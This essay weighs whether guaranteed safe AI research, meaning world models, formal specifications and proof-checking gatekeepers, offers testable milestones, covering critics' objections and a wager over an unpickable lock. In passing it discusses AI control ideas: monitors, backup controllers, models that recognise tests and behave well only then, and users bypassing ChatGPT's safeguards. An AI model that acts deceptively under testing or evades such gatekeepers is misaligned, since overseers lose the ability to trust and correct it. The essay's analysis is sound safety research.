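# Does guaranteed safe AI offer near-term testable milestones? The charge and the evidence

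## What guaranteed safe AI promises, and what would count as a test

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research programmes that aim to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. Such a guarantee would be a proved statement about what a system will do, such as an upper limit on the probability that it injures someone. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They modelled it on the certification of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, where the developer has to show that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) mostly rely on tests instead. They question a model, ask skilled people to attack it, and fix the faults they find. Critics charge that guaranteed safe AI research produces nothing that anyone can check soon, least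 of all against frontier models. Whether they are right depends on what the guarantee consists of and what would count as a test of it.

Guaranteed safe AI draws on old ideas. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the agenda, traced the debate over proving properties of programs from Alan Turing's proofs in 1949 to a 1979 paper in which three computer scientists warned against designing programming languages around verification. In 1998, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof about itself. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made proof-carrying code the foundation of a plan for controlling advanced AI. At the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety later that year, Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and David Dalrymple found that their separate agendas had much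 in common, and the 2024 paper grew out of that meeting. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding a programme along the same lines in 2024.

### Three components and their levels

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable, often with a limit on the probability of harm. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification.

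In guaranteed safe AI, a world model is ideally something that people can read and audit. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) discusses another current meaning of the term, a representation of the world inside an AI system. Guaranteed safe AI includes a world model because harm happens in the world, and without one a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Whether medical advice hurts the patient, for example, depends on much more than the wording of the question and the answer.

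Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, gives a sample specification. It requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. The world model therefore has to predict what happens both under the controller and when the AI does nothing. It also has to represent both uncertainty that a modeller can put odds on and Knightian uncertainty, where there is no basis for odds. So the formal definition lets a world model return a set of probability distributions for each state and action, where an ordinary simulator would return one.

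Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would give if they worked.

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model (0–5) | None, or a black-box simulator learned from data | Probabilistic causal models; at level 3, human experts audit them in full | Verified abstractions of physical law; at level 5 no model at all, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
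| Safety specification (0–7) | None, or the intuitions of a pool of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties; logical formulas with some terms left to neural networks | A complete encoding of everything humans might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or ad hoc testing | Automated search for inputs that break the system; coverage of every input given infinite time | A sound bound on the probability of failure; at level 10, a proof short enough for people to read |

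For strong guarantees, they ask for a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can report after a finite run how much of the system's range of behaviour it has not covered. A single system may mix levels, for example with a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

This breadth makes the family hard to test as a whole. It includes both proving that one program obeys one hand-written rule and trying to write down everything people want, and success at the first is weak evidence that the second can be done. The definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit. A verifier may run forever and return better and better estimates, so its output at any given time can't show that it has failed.

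### One action through a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a component that lets an AI's output take effect only after the verifier has accepted it. ARIA (2024) gave electricity grid balancing as an example, and a simplified grid is enough to show the steps.

Suppose an AI controls a large battery on a power grid. Engineers have written a world model that covers the capacity of the lines, the range of likely demand and the chance that a generator trips. Their specification limits the probability of an overload in the next hour to 1 in 10,000. The AI proposes to discharge the battery at 40 megawatts for five minutes and submits a proof certificate, which is evidence that this action keeps the risk under the limit, written in a form that a small trusted program called the verifier can check. The gatekeeper releases the command only if the verifier confirms every step of the certificate.

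Blocking can itself be dangerous, because a grid cannot go without a controller. Dalrymple describes an arrangement in which, before each action, the verifier must certify that a backup controller could still very likely return the system to a safe state afterwards. The backup need not be good at anything else. If a certification fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already established that it can very likely recover. Each step's safety depends on the step before, as in a proof by induction. The alternative is to verify the whole controller once, before deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues count both approaches as guaranteed safe AI.

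All this is practical only because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product can be infeasible. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, yet the checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python. So the AI that searches for a proof can be opaque or even hostile. In their scheme, it may write the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker.

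The checker cannot verify whether the engineers described the grid correctly or limited the right risk. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis that ARIA's programme adopted in 2026, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in these specifications and the assumptions around them as machines take over the proving.

### The claim that there is no other path

Tegmark and Omohundro had earlier made a stronger claim than the 2024 paper. Their subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities). They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They add that a computer has finitely many states, and reason that if no proof exists that it keeps some safety property, there must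 be a way to violate that property, which a sufficiently capable and malicious AGI may well find. They conclude that people need technology for which a safety proof exists, and need to have the proof itself, because an adversary can manufacture or manipulate any weaker kind of evidence.

The theorem is too weak to support the subtitle. It puts no limit on the length of the proof, and for a finite machine the only available proof might be a list of every state, which no real computer could finish. It also applies only to a formal description of the machine. Attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about the hardware as well.

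The remaining claim is narrower and concerns confidence. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish between AGI turning out to be safe and people having very good grounds for believing that it is, and they argue that only proof supplies those grounds. Even here, the text is more cautious than the title, and ends by saying that provable safety "may be the only guaranteed solution". Both men also signed the 2024 paper, which says that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees and recommends it as part of a portfolio that includes ordinary testing. The 2023 paper predicts that the approach will "soon" be technically feasible.

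### An average and a bound

Dalrymple's thesis sets the usual standard for releasing a model beside the one that ARIA's programme prefers. In an evaluation, the tester has a finite set *Q* of questions, samples the model's answers, and estimates how often they are unsafe. The developer releases the model if

average over *q* ∈ *Q* of Pr(the answer to *q* is unsafe) ≤ *p*.

For a guarantee, the modellers describe a family *I*, possibly infinite, of initial conditions in which the system might find itself. The developer deploys the system if

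for every *C* ∈ *I*, Pr(the trajectory starting from *C* is unsafe) ≤ *p*.

A trajectory is everything that happens after the start, in the surroundings as well as in the AI.

Replacing "average" with "every" changes which failures count against the model. If *Q* holds 10,000 questions and the model answers five of them unsafely, the average is 0.05 per cent, and the model can be released under a limit of 0.1 per cent. Some phrasing outside *Q* may draw a dangerous answer every time without changing that average. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Under the second standard, a single bad *C* anywhere in *I* refutes the claim. But sampling cannot establish a claim about infinitely many conditions, so the developer needs a proof.

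The evaluation has the clear advantage of running the real model. The trajectories in the second formula occur inside the world model, and the guarantee does not cover any condition that the modellers left out of *I*. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to quantify the effect of errors in the world model. If it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, then a policy proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, an error rate of one in a million leaves a guarantee of 99.9 per cent, while one in a thousand leaves about 37 per cent. They answer the worry that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. That seems right, but writing an assumption down does not make *ε* small,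 and somebody still has to estimate it.

### Sound bounds and useless ones

A bound on the probability of failure is sound if the true probability, relative to the world model, never exceeds it. Modellers who do not know exactly how something behaves can still get sound bounds by overapproximating, which means using a model that allows for everything the real thing can do and possibly more. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for humans, whom nobody can model both accurately and legibly. The model lists a range of possible human behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the AI system is safe against all of them.

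A self-driving car's model might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to three metres a second. If the car is safe against every such pedestrian, it is safe against real pedestrians who stay within that speed. But the verifier will raise false alarms, rejecting some manoeuvres that would cause an accident only if a pedestrian behaved implausibly. If the model allowed thirty metres a second, the verifier might reject everything except staying parked.

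The extreme case is a vacuous bound, which is true but too loose to rule anything out. An example is "The probability of a collision is at most 100 per cent", which is true of any car. The formal definition in the 2024 paper allows such bounds. A verifier returns a set of values between 0 and 1, and one that always returns the whole interval is never wrong. Less extreme cases are easier to miss. A proved bound of 30 per cent rules out some possibilities, but it doesn't show that a system meets a specification of 1 in 10,000. An announcement that a team has proved a sound bound therefore means little unless readers know the number and whether the team named its target beforehand.

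### Four questions for a milestone

A testable milestone is a stated result with a date and a criterion that outsiders can use to judge whether it was achieved. Four questions help determine whether a promise or demonstration qualifies, and how strongly it counts against the critics' charge.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that an AI system able to formalise and prove mathematics at expert level may be achievable "in the coming years". That phrase sets no deadline, so the forecast would be confirmed if such a system were built, but there is no date by which it would have failed.

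*Can it fail?* Someone must be able to describe in advance an outcome that would count against the claim. Vacuous bounds, guarantees that hold only in the limit, and goals that sponsors can redefine along the way don't meet this requirement.

Proof certificates are easier for outsiders to check than most evidence in AI safety, because a sceptic can rerun the checker without trusting whoever found the proof. But the sceptic also needs the specification and the world model, so outsiders can conclude little from a certificate about a system that its owner keeps private.

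*Does the result bear on frontier models?* Much of the evidence comes from toy domains, settings small enough to model completely. A result from one of these may be tied to a date, falsifiable and open to checking, and still not persuade the critics. A result can bear on a frontier model by applying to something the model produces, such as a program, even if the model itself remains a black box. Proving something about the network itself is much harder.

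The answers to these questions differ widely among the examples in the 2024 paper. In one example, frontier models such as GPT-4 or Claude translate software from C to Rust. The specification requires the two programs to be equivalent and the new one to be free of listed classes of security flaw. A translation can fail to meet that specification, and outsiders could check whether it did. The example lacks only a date and a particular program to translate. In another example, an AI designs interventions in the climate, and the specification is that the climate system should remain stable and the ecosystem healthy. People would have to decide what "stable" means before they could set a date for meeting that specification.

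## The charge and the first replies

In early 2025 Nora Ammann published an essay defending guaranteed safe AI and named two critiques as the most substantive on record, Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Hatfield-Dodds's short talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Readers continued the argument in the comments under Ammann's and Dickson's essays, where they tend to mix four complaints. The first is that advocates have demonstrated nothing. The second is that they argue the work is feasible by pointing to simple, closed systems, but argue it is important by pointing to powerful general AI. The third is that their tools will arrive only when AI is so capable that the plan no longer matters. The fourth is that no result could ever show the programme to be wrong.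 These complaints need different answers, and some replies answer one while conceding another.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to papers that, in his view, substantially over-claim, but in the talk he calls formal verification an important part of a portfolio of safety research. He maintained Hypothesis, a software testing library that he estimates has about a million users. A programmer writes a rule that should always hold, such as that sorting a list never changes its length, and the library generates random inputs to look for one that breaks it. Hatfield-Dodds was at the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their 2024 paper. He turned down an offer of co-authorship and later wrote that he admired the people but did not believe the core claims.

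### No demonstration

In a comment under Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware", a software industry term for a product that a company announces but never releases. He wrote that more papers and posts, however detailed, would not persuade him, but that he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet he had made about an unpickable lock.

Andrew Dickson had made a related point in 2024, arguing that if strong proofs about complex systems in the physical world were practical, real examples should already come to mind. He compared guaranteed safe AI with structural engineering, where people model the forces on a bridge and estimate its tolerances. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI want to go far beyond that by adding a formal safety specification and proving that the system meets it. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on provably safe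 systems, replied that the rarity of formal methods is indeed some evidence of big obstacles. But he argued that past practice was a poor guide because attackers were about to become much stronger and AI much better at mathematics.

Another commenter thought "vaporware" unfair, since the framework paper was less than a year old and the 2023 paper about eighteen months old. ARIA and others were funding projects that should serve as tests, and the commenter knew of no researcher who had promised a significant project for 2024. Several researchers preferred to clarify the concepts first and wait for AI that could do more of the formal work. The commenter agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but thought the wait hardly compared with that for *Duke Nukem Forever*, a video game that took about fourteen years to appear.

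That is a fair answer to the word "vaporware", which suggests a broken promise, but it also concedes much of the charge. If nobody had promised a result for 2024, outsiders had nothing to measure the work against that year.

Smith (2026) has since reported, in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, that Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Critics who say there is no demonstration now have to specify what kind is missing. These proofs concern programs, so they are much better evidence about verifiers than about world models.

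Ammann defends guaranteed safe AI without relying on demonstrations, arguing that it merits serious investment before anyone knows whether it will succeed and that no critique so far undermines that claim. Ammann explicitly does not promise that the approach will work or that it will deal with every risk from AI. The essay proposes an "anytime" portfolio, in which funders back several lines of research at once so that the best available techniques are in use whenever dangerous systems arrive. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Ammann also thinks the approach is useful because it makes people state their assumptions.

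The two sides are closer on funding than their tone suggests, because Hatfield-Dodds also wants a portfolio. Ammann's argument shows that some money should go to the work, but not how much. It also gets weaker with time. A lack of results was a poor reason to refuse funding in early 2025, but it would be a better one after several years of well-funded effort.

### Closed domains and general AI

Hatfield-Dodds's second complaint is that when feasibility is in question, advocates talk about well-understood closed domains, which leave out things like natural language, but when importance is in question, they talk about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI. He concedes that the two claims often come from different people, but says this doesn't make the pattern less frustrating.

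Ammann's essay gives some support to the charge. It cites uses in passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as grounds for optimism. But it also says guaranteed safe AI will be needed when systems may no longer be safe to interact with directly, because they might model and exploit human psychology. A railway has a limited set of tracks and signals, and engineers agree on what a collision is, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a conversation can manipulate someone.

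A commenter who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis (automatically writing programs from specifications) pressed Ammann on this passage, asking how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology or specify that an AI must not exploit it. If the real proposal was to confine such systems to tasks where formal verification works, the commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work those tasks represent. The request is reasonable, and an estimate would give both sides something to check.

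In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds explains why he expects closed-domain successes to transfer badly. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification meant to ensure them, the implementation, and reality, and sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between them. A proof can connect an implementation to its specification. But he thinks the three-part scheme of world model, specification and verifier hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather that person worked directly on threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and giving reasons to think it would or wouldn't.

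The sharpest disagreement was over machines that synthesise DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested putting such machines under provable controls. Hatfield-Dodds took them to mean that a machine should verify that each sequence is safe for humans. He said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because so much of human biology is still unknown. Dickson also concluded that a proof of harmlessness would require simulations of entire human bodies, with some 36 trillion cells each, running for years.

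Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had proposed nothing of the kind. In their proposal, a biosafety board would draw up a whitelist of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that no user, human or AI, can get the machine to synthesise any other sequence. That is a problem for computer scientists and hardware engineers, and it looks far easier than the one the critics attacked.

The whitelist makes the proposal feasible by shrinking what the proof covers, so Hatfield-Dodds is right that feasibility came from closing the domain. The board has to judge without a proof which sequences are safe, and researchers who want a new sequence have to wait for its decision. But a closed domain can matter a great deal if a dangerous AI would have to pass through it. To produce a pathogen, an AI would need someone or something to make the DNA, and a secure synthesiser would block one route without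 anybody having to model the AI. How much this protects people depends on how many such bottlenecks exist and whether an AI can get around them.

Many dangers have no bottleneck, even when only software is involved. A commenter on Dickson's essay gave the example of a program written in C, which could carry a proof that it never writes outside its allotted memory, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But a proof that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown flaw in an old database server somewhere on the internet would need a specification describing every system the program might reach, including flaws that nobody has found. A programmer can specify how the program itself should behave, but specifying that it harms nothing else is much harder, and most fears about advanced AI concern that kind of harm.

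Some researchers dispute the claim that formal methods cannot be applied to language. PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a keynote at a programming-languages meeting in June 2026, describes frameworks for certifying chatbots against catastrophic conversational risks. The speaker claims guarantees that generalise better than benchmarks or red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). If the claim holds up, Hatfield-Dodds defined the feasible domains too narrowly. However, a certificate about what a chatbot is likely to say does not establish how its words will affect the reader.

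### Tools that may come too late

The third complaint came from an otherwise fairly sympathetic commenter, who agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that most of the proposals were in their infancy, or wouldn't work without AI "so good that the plan would be wholly irrelevant". But the commenter thought enough could be salvaged to be useful, mainly in software security. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed better software security but said it was not really an AI safety agenda.

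This complaint is about whether AI will be able to write the world models and proofs before ungated AI becomes too dangerous to use. If that ability comes well before the danger, people will have some time to build gatekeepers. If the danger comes first, the gatekeepers will arrive after the period in which they were most needed. The order can't be determined from the mathematics.

Omohundro replies that the scheme already allows for a capable and hostile AI, so capability alone doesn't make the plan irrelevant. It becomes irrelevant if capable AI is already acting on the world through channels that no gatekeeper controls. Omohundro expects older systems not designed for verification to remain open to attack during the transition, which he writes "may involve great hardship and loss of life".

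A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI was more optimistic and called the approach "antifragile to next year's language models", meaning that better models make it stronger. Many safety techniques weaken as models improve, because more capable models are harder to supervise. The commenter still agreed with most of Hatfield-Dodds's talk, and saw guaranteed safe AI as a source of a few slices of Swiss cheese, a metaphor from accident research in which every layer of protection has holes and safety depends on the holes not lining up. The commenter admitted that "guaranteed" is a misnomer for such work.

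The proving part of the plan had advanced quickly by late 2026. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that AI has made formal verification mainstream over the previous twelve months. That counts against the third complaint, since the proving tools arrived while people were still deciding how to control AI. Keles adds that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that hearing a system described as verified does not make him confident in it. Even with faster proving, people still have to judge the specification and the world model.

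### Why empiricists want quick results

Most AI safety research is experimental. In ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple notes that the major frontier laboratories pursue safety approaches that do not aim for proof-like guarantees. The same document counts about 3 papers on formal methods in AI in 2018 and 30 in 2023, compared with more than 1,000 a year on large language models.

Habit explains part of this, but there is also a good argument for it. Researchers who train neural networks can seldom predict from theory what a change will do, so they make the change and test it. When a test fails, they have the input that caused the failure and can start work on it the same day. They learn much less from an unfinished proof, because they can't tell whether the property is false, the property is true but hard to prove, or the prover is too weak. A team can spend years on a world model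 before it learns that the model leaves out something important. Researchers also fool themselves, and frequent testing limits how far wrong they can go. Hatfield-Dodds ended his demand for a demonstration with "Nullius in verba", the motto of the Royal Society, which means roughly "take nobody's word for it".

Tests can also put a number on safety. Suppose a tester puts 3,000 independent questions to a model and gets no unsafe answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of a clean run is

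(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

At *p* = 0.1 per cent this comes to about 5 per cent, and at any higher failure rate it is smaller. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For *n* clean tests, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. A single unsafe answer among the 3,000 would immediately raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent and give the tester a specific failure to study.

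By the same arithmetic, showing that a system meets Dalrymple's sample specification, a chance of harm below 1 in 10,000, would take about 30,000 tests with no harm. A limit of one in a billion would take about 3 billion.

The bound also depends on whether the tests are independent and on where the questions come from. If the tester really has 30 questions in 100 wordings each, and the model treats all the wordings alike, the sample amounts to 30 tests and the bound rises to about 9.5 per cent. Or suppose that one in ten million of the questions in the tester's pool uses a phrasing that always draws a dangerous answer. A sample of 3,000 has about a 0.03 per cent chance of including that phrasing, but an attacker who discovers it will use it every time.

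Dalrymple and colleagues build much of their case on this weakness. An adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A deceptive model may recognise a test and behave well only then, so more tests of the same kind won't help. These are strong objections to relying on tests alone, but they do not show that a proof would do better in practice, because an adversary can also look for conditions that the modellers left out.

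### Whether real safety implies a proof

Omohundro thinks the critics have the logic backwards. In a long reply to Hatfield-Dodds, he argued that a complex system with no formal proof of its safety properties is very likely unsafe, and that powerful AI will find the holes. He also wrote that nobody claims formal verification makes safety easy. Elsewhere he made the more careful claim that if a system really does guarantee a safety property, a proof of that exists, and making the proof explicit has many benefits "if it is practical".

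The argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, and it has a gap besides the problem of enormously long proofs. A safety property might hold in the one system people care about without following from the axioms they wrote down. For example, a program with unlimited memory could work through everything provable from the usual axioms of mathematics and open a valve if it ever derives 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe because the valve will stay shut forever, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the axioms cannot prove that it will.

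No engineer would build a safety system like that. When people object that no method can verify every possible program, Omohundro reasonably replies that designers don't need one, because they can choose designs they are able to verify. A real computer also has finite memory, which removes the logical obstacle, though the practical one remains. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, drew a different conclusion from Gödel. It announced a proof that extends the logic of the incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for monitoring AI systems continuously and updating their security.

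Even with the logic repaired, the existence of a proof falls well short of showing that anyone who lacks it is probably unsafe. People built bridges that stood for centuries before they could calculate the loads. Omohundro's better point is that nobody was searching those bridges for the one stone whose removal would bring them down. Against an intelligent attacker, a rare flaw is nearly as bad as a common one and a record of past safety is weaker evidence, so proofs are more valuable. But their value does not indicate how soon anyone will have them for the systems that matter, so the necessity argument cannot substitute for a milestone.

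### What "unfalsifiable" could mean

The fourth complaint comes from exchanges in which the framework's standard seemed to shift. Dickson had written that advocates hoped for failure rates of effectively 0 per cent. A commenter objected that the framework includes probability limits and many levels of verifier. Dickson replied that, by the framework's own ranking, even level 0, which has no quantitative guarantee, technically counts as guaranteed safe AI. But Dickson argued that the interesting cases need near certainty, because a DNA synthesiser that makes a bioweapon 1 per cent of the time would reassure no one. Dickson also suspected that a proof giving 50 per cent confidence would need almost as detailed a model as one giving nearly 100 per cent, and invited counterexamples.

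Critics who find this hard to pin down may call it "unfalsifiable". The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. Whether guaranteed safe AI meets that standard depends on which of its claims is being discussed.

It would be odd to fault guaranteed safe AI because observations can't refute its theorems, since the same is true of all mathematics. For example, "In this world model, the controller overloads the grid with probability at most 1 in 10,000 in any hour" is a mathematical statement, and nothing that happens on a real grid can refute it.

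The claim that the world model fits the real grid is empirical, and Popper's test suits it well. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees. Although the model gives no exact value, a reading of 51 would refute it. No reading could refute a model that allowed any temperature, but such a model would support only vacuous bounds.

Claims about probability are harder to test because no single event can disprove them. Suppose the grid's operators see three overloads in the first 1,000 hours. If the true chance were at most 1 in 10,000 each hour, the probability of three or more would be only about 1 in 6,500, so the operators would have good reason to reject the model. Confirming the limit with 95 per cent confidence by observation alone would take much longer, about 30,000 hours (nearly three and a half years) without an overload.

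Omohundro has argued that physics gives world models a reliable foundation. He says that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models that connect to them. A commenter offered to bet against this at high odds. The commenter argued that, whatever the status of the fundamental laws, engineers connect one level of description to the next with local approximations and a great deal of measurement, and that someone who knew only quantum field theory would have no idea how water freezes under pressure. Another commenter defended Omohundro's physics but thought the sceptic was probably right about formal verification. If world models are justified by measurement, measurement can also refute them, so in this respect the critics' own argument counts against the word "unfalsifiable".

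Ammann proposes to use this openness while a system is running. Monitors would compare incoming data with the world model and, at the first serious mismatch, switch the AI off or hand control to a trusted backup. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This overlooks that the guarantee depends on the model being right, which is what the monitors check. His remark does show that the word "guarantee" alone leaves out this condition. Monitoring also works best when errors show up as small anomalies before they do damage. If the specification is that humanity never loses control of an AI, the first clear evidence that the model is wrong could be that loss of control.

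The last claim is a forecast that this research will one day yield useful guarantees for advanced AI. Without a date, no failure can refute it, because the advocates can always ask for another year. The critics have a point here, though it applies to most young research programmes. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who revised Popper's account, thought it a mistake to abandon such programmes at the first setback. He judged them over time by whether their revisions led to new predictions, some of which came true, or only explained away what went wrong. He called the first kind of programme progressive and the second degenerating.

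The claims made for guaranteed safe AI have become more modest. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of people who want to be sure that their AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". The 2024 framework allowed for probabilistic bounds, and by 2025 at least one researcher in the field was content with a "Swiss cheese" approach, which layers several imperfect safeguards. A critic could call this degeneration in Lakatos's sense, although no failed test forced the changes and the claims came from different people, some of whom may never have believed the stronger version. Judging whether the programme is degenerating requires a record of predictions made in advance and specific enough to fail. Hatfield-Dodds's bet about the lock was an early attempt to create one.

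## The wager on an unpickable lock

The lock that Hatfield-Dodds bet on began as one of fourteen project ideas. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) listed them in a summary of a conversation about where the field might go and what work would advance it. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the 2024 framework paper, posted the summary on 10 August under the name bgold on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often argue. Tegmark and Omohundro had already ended their 2023 paper with a list of challenge problems, but this time a critic offered to bet against some of the projects.

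### Fourteen projects without dates

Most of the projects would build things that other people need before they can prove anything. Some deal with specifications, including one to build a library of reusable safety requirements. Another would translate between formal languages, so that a programmer using Dafny, a language for verified software, could use theorems proved in Lean. Two would formalize engineering disciplines, one of them devoted to mechanical engineering. The list also includes tamper-evident sensors, "digital twins" (accurate simulations of real systems) and small demonstration networks, such as a provably secure camera system, that governments could adopt after an AI-caused disaster.

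None of the fourteen projects has a deadline, and only the lock project has both a particular object and a stated condition that the object must meet. Project 6 comes close. It would require a demonstration that an adversary with specified capabilities cannot push a system into a specified unsafe state. That is a good template for a criterion, but someone has to choose the system, the capabilities and the unsafe state before a team can fail to meet it. It is hard to see what would count as failure for another project, "improve methods for creating formal specifications".

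Goldhaber and Omohundro did not press for early results because they thought it better to prepare for powerful future AI tools than to put large efforts into building systems with the tools of 2024. In their example, a software team might spend a year building a system that uses AI to control an industrial process safely, and two years later an AI might produce a verified version in an afternoon. The advice makes sense if the tools arrive on time, and they reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs within about two years. But anyone who follows it will have few results to show in the meantime.

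### Why a lock

Project 8 is a "provably unpickable mechanical lock". Its designers would simulate locks and ways of picking them, check human designs, and have AI generate new designs, each with a proof that mechanical picking cannot open the lock.

In an ordinary pin tumbler lock, a row of spring-loaded pins stops a cylinder from turning until the key lifts every pin to the right height. With five pins and ten possible heights for each, there are 100,000 possible keys. A picker doesn't have to try them all, because no manufacturer can line up the holes perfectly. When the picker applies a slight turning force, one pin binds before the others. The picker raises it until it sets, then feels for the next one that binds. Finding all five heights this way takes at most about 50 steps. A bump key takes even less skill. The attacker files every cut on a key to the maximum depth, inserts it and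 taps it with a mallet, which makes the pins jump and lets the cylinder turn.

In the comments under the post, Omohundro suggested a way to prevent this. In today's locks, the parts that sense the shape of the key also check whether it is correct, so an attacker who can touch them learns something about the right key. Omohundro would physically separate the sensing from the checking. A picker then couldn't tell when a single pin was correct and would have to guess among all the possible keys.

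Hatfield-Dodds called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". A crux is a question whose answer would change somebody's mind about a larger dispute. This one is compact because the lock requires a small version of every part of a guaranteed safe system. The world model describes how the metal parts move, bend and wear. The specification defines what counts as opening the lock without its key, and the verifier checks the proof. Then people who had no part in the proof attack the real lock to test whether the world model matches it. Hatfield-Dodds doubts this step most. Goldhaber agreed that the lock felt like a crux for many parts of the agenda.

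### The terms

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 of his own money, at odds of up to 10 to 1, against the lock and against project 3 (a library of machine learning methods with provable bounds on their behaviour). He also offered to bet against other projects with a physical component if the parties could agree on terms. He called most of the list "far too vague for me to have an opinion on". He predicted that nobody would attempt the lock, or that it would fail in design or manufacture, or that someone would pick it.

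Omohundro declined the bet, writing that he was "not into betting" and was claiming that the projects should happen, not that they will. He added that they weren't easy but that he saw no huge barriers. This is a reasonable position for someone urging others to do the work, but it gives outsiders nothing to check.

Goldhaber, who wrote the comment described earlier that called "vaporware" an unfair word for the field, took the bet. He put up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000, and the two agreed on four ways the bet could end.

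| What happens | Result | Goldhaber | Hatfield-Dodds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2026 there is no verified design for an unpickable lock, or nobody has made three consistent copies | Hatfield-Dodds wins | loses $1,000 | gains $1,000 |
| Someone picks a verified lock by the end of 2027 | Hatfield-Dodds wins | loses $1,000 | gains $1,000 |
| Experts make credible attempts by the end of 2027 and fail | Goldhaber wins | gains $10,000 | loses $10,000 |
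| It is unclear whether production happened, or nobody makes a credible attempt | Neutral | gives $500 to charity | gives $5,000 to charity |

Hatfield-Dodds suggested an open challenge at DEF CON, a hacker convention, as an example of a credible attempt.

The only real disagreement was about the three copies. Goldhaber thought a single prototype would still be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock people can make only once is not usable. He added that someone might bend a part a few hours into a challenge, so that even the key no longer worked, and the contest would end with only a partial attempt. Goldhaber accepted this.

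Hatfield-Dodds added that the design must allow at least a thousand distinct keys for which the proof holds, though nobody has to manufacture them all. People trying to pick the lock must also have the design in advance. The workings of existing locks are widely known, so if this design were secret, a failure to pick the lock might only reflect that secrecy. To settle disputes, the two men chose a member of the LessWrong team who goes by Raemon. He said he would probably defer in practice to a majority vote of Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum.

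### What the odds imply

If *p* is the probability that Goldhaber wins, and neutral outcomes are ignored, his average gain in dollars is

10,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 11,000*p* − 1,000.

This is positive when *p* is greater than 1 in 11, or about 9.1 per cent. Taking the bet therefore did not commit Goldhaber to the view that anyone would probably build the lock. Someone who gave it an 85 per cent chance of failing should still have accepted. Hatfield-Dodds needed *p* to be below 9.1 per cent to expect a profit.

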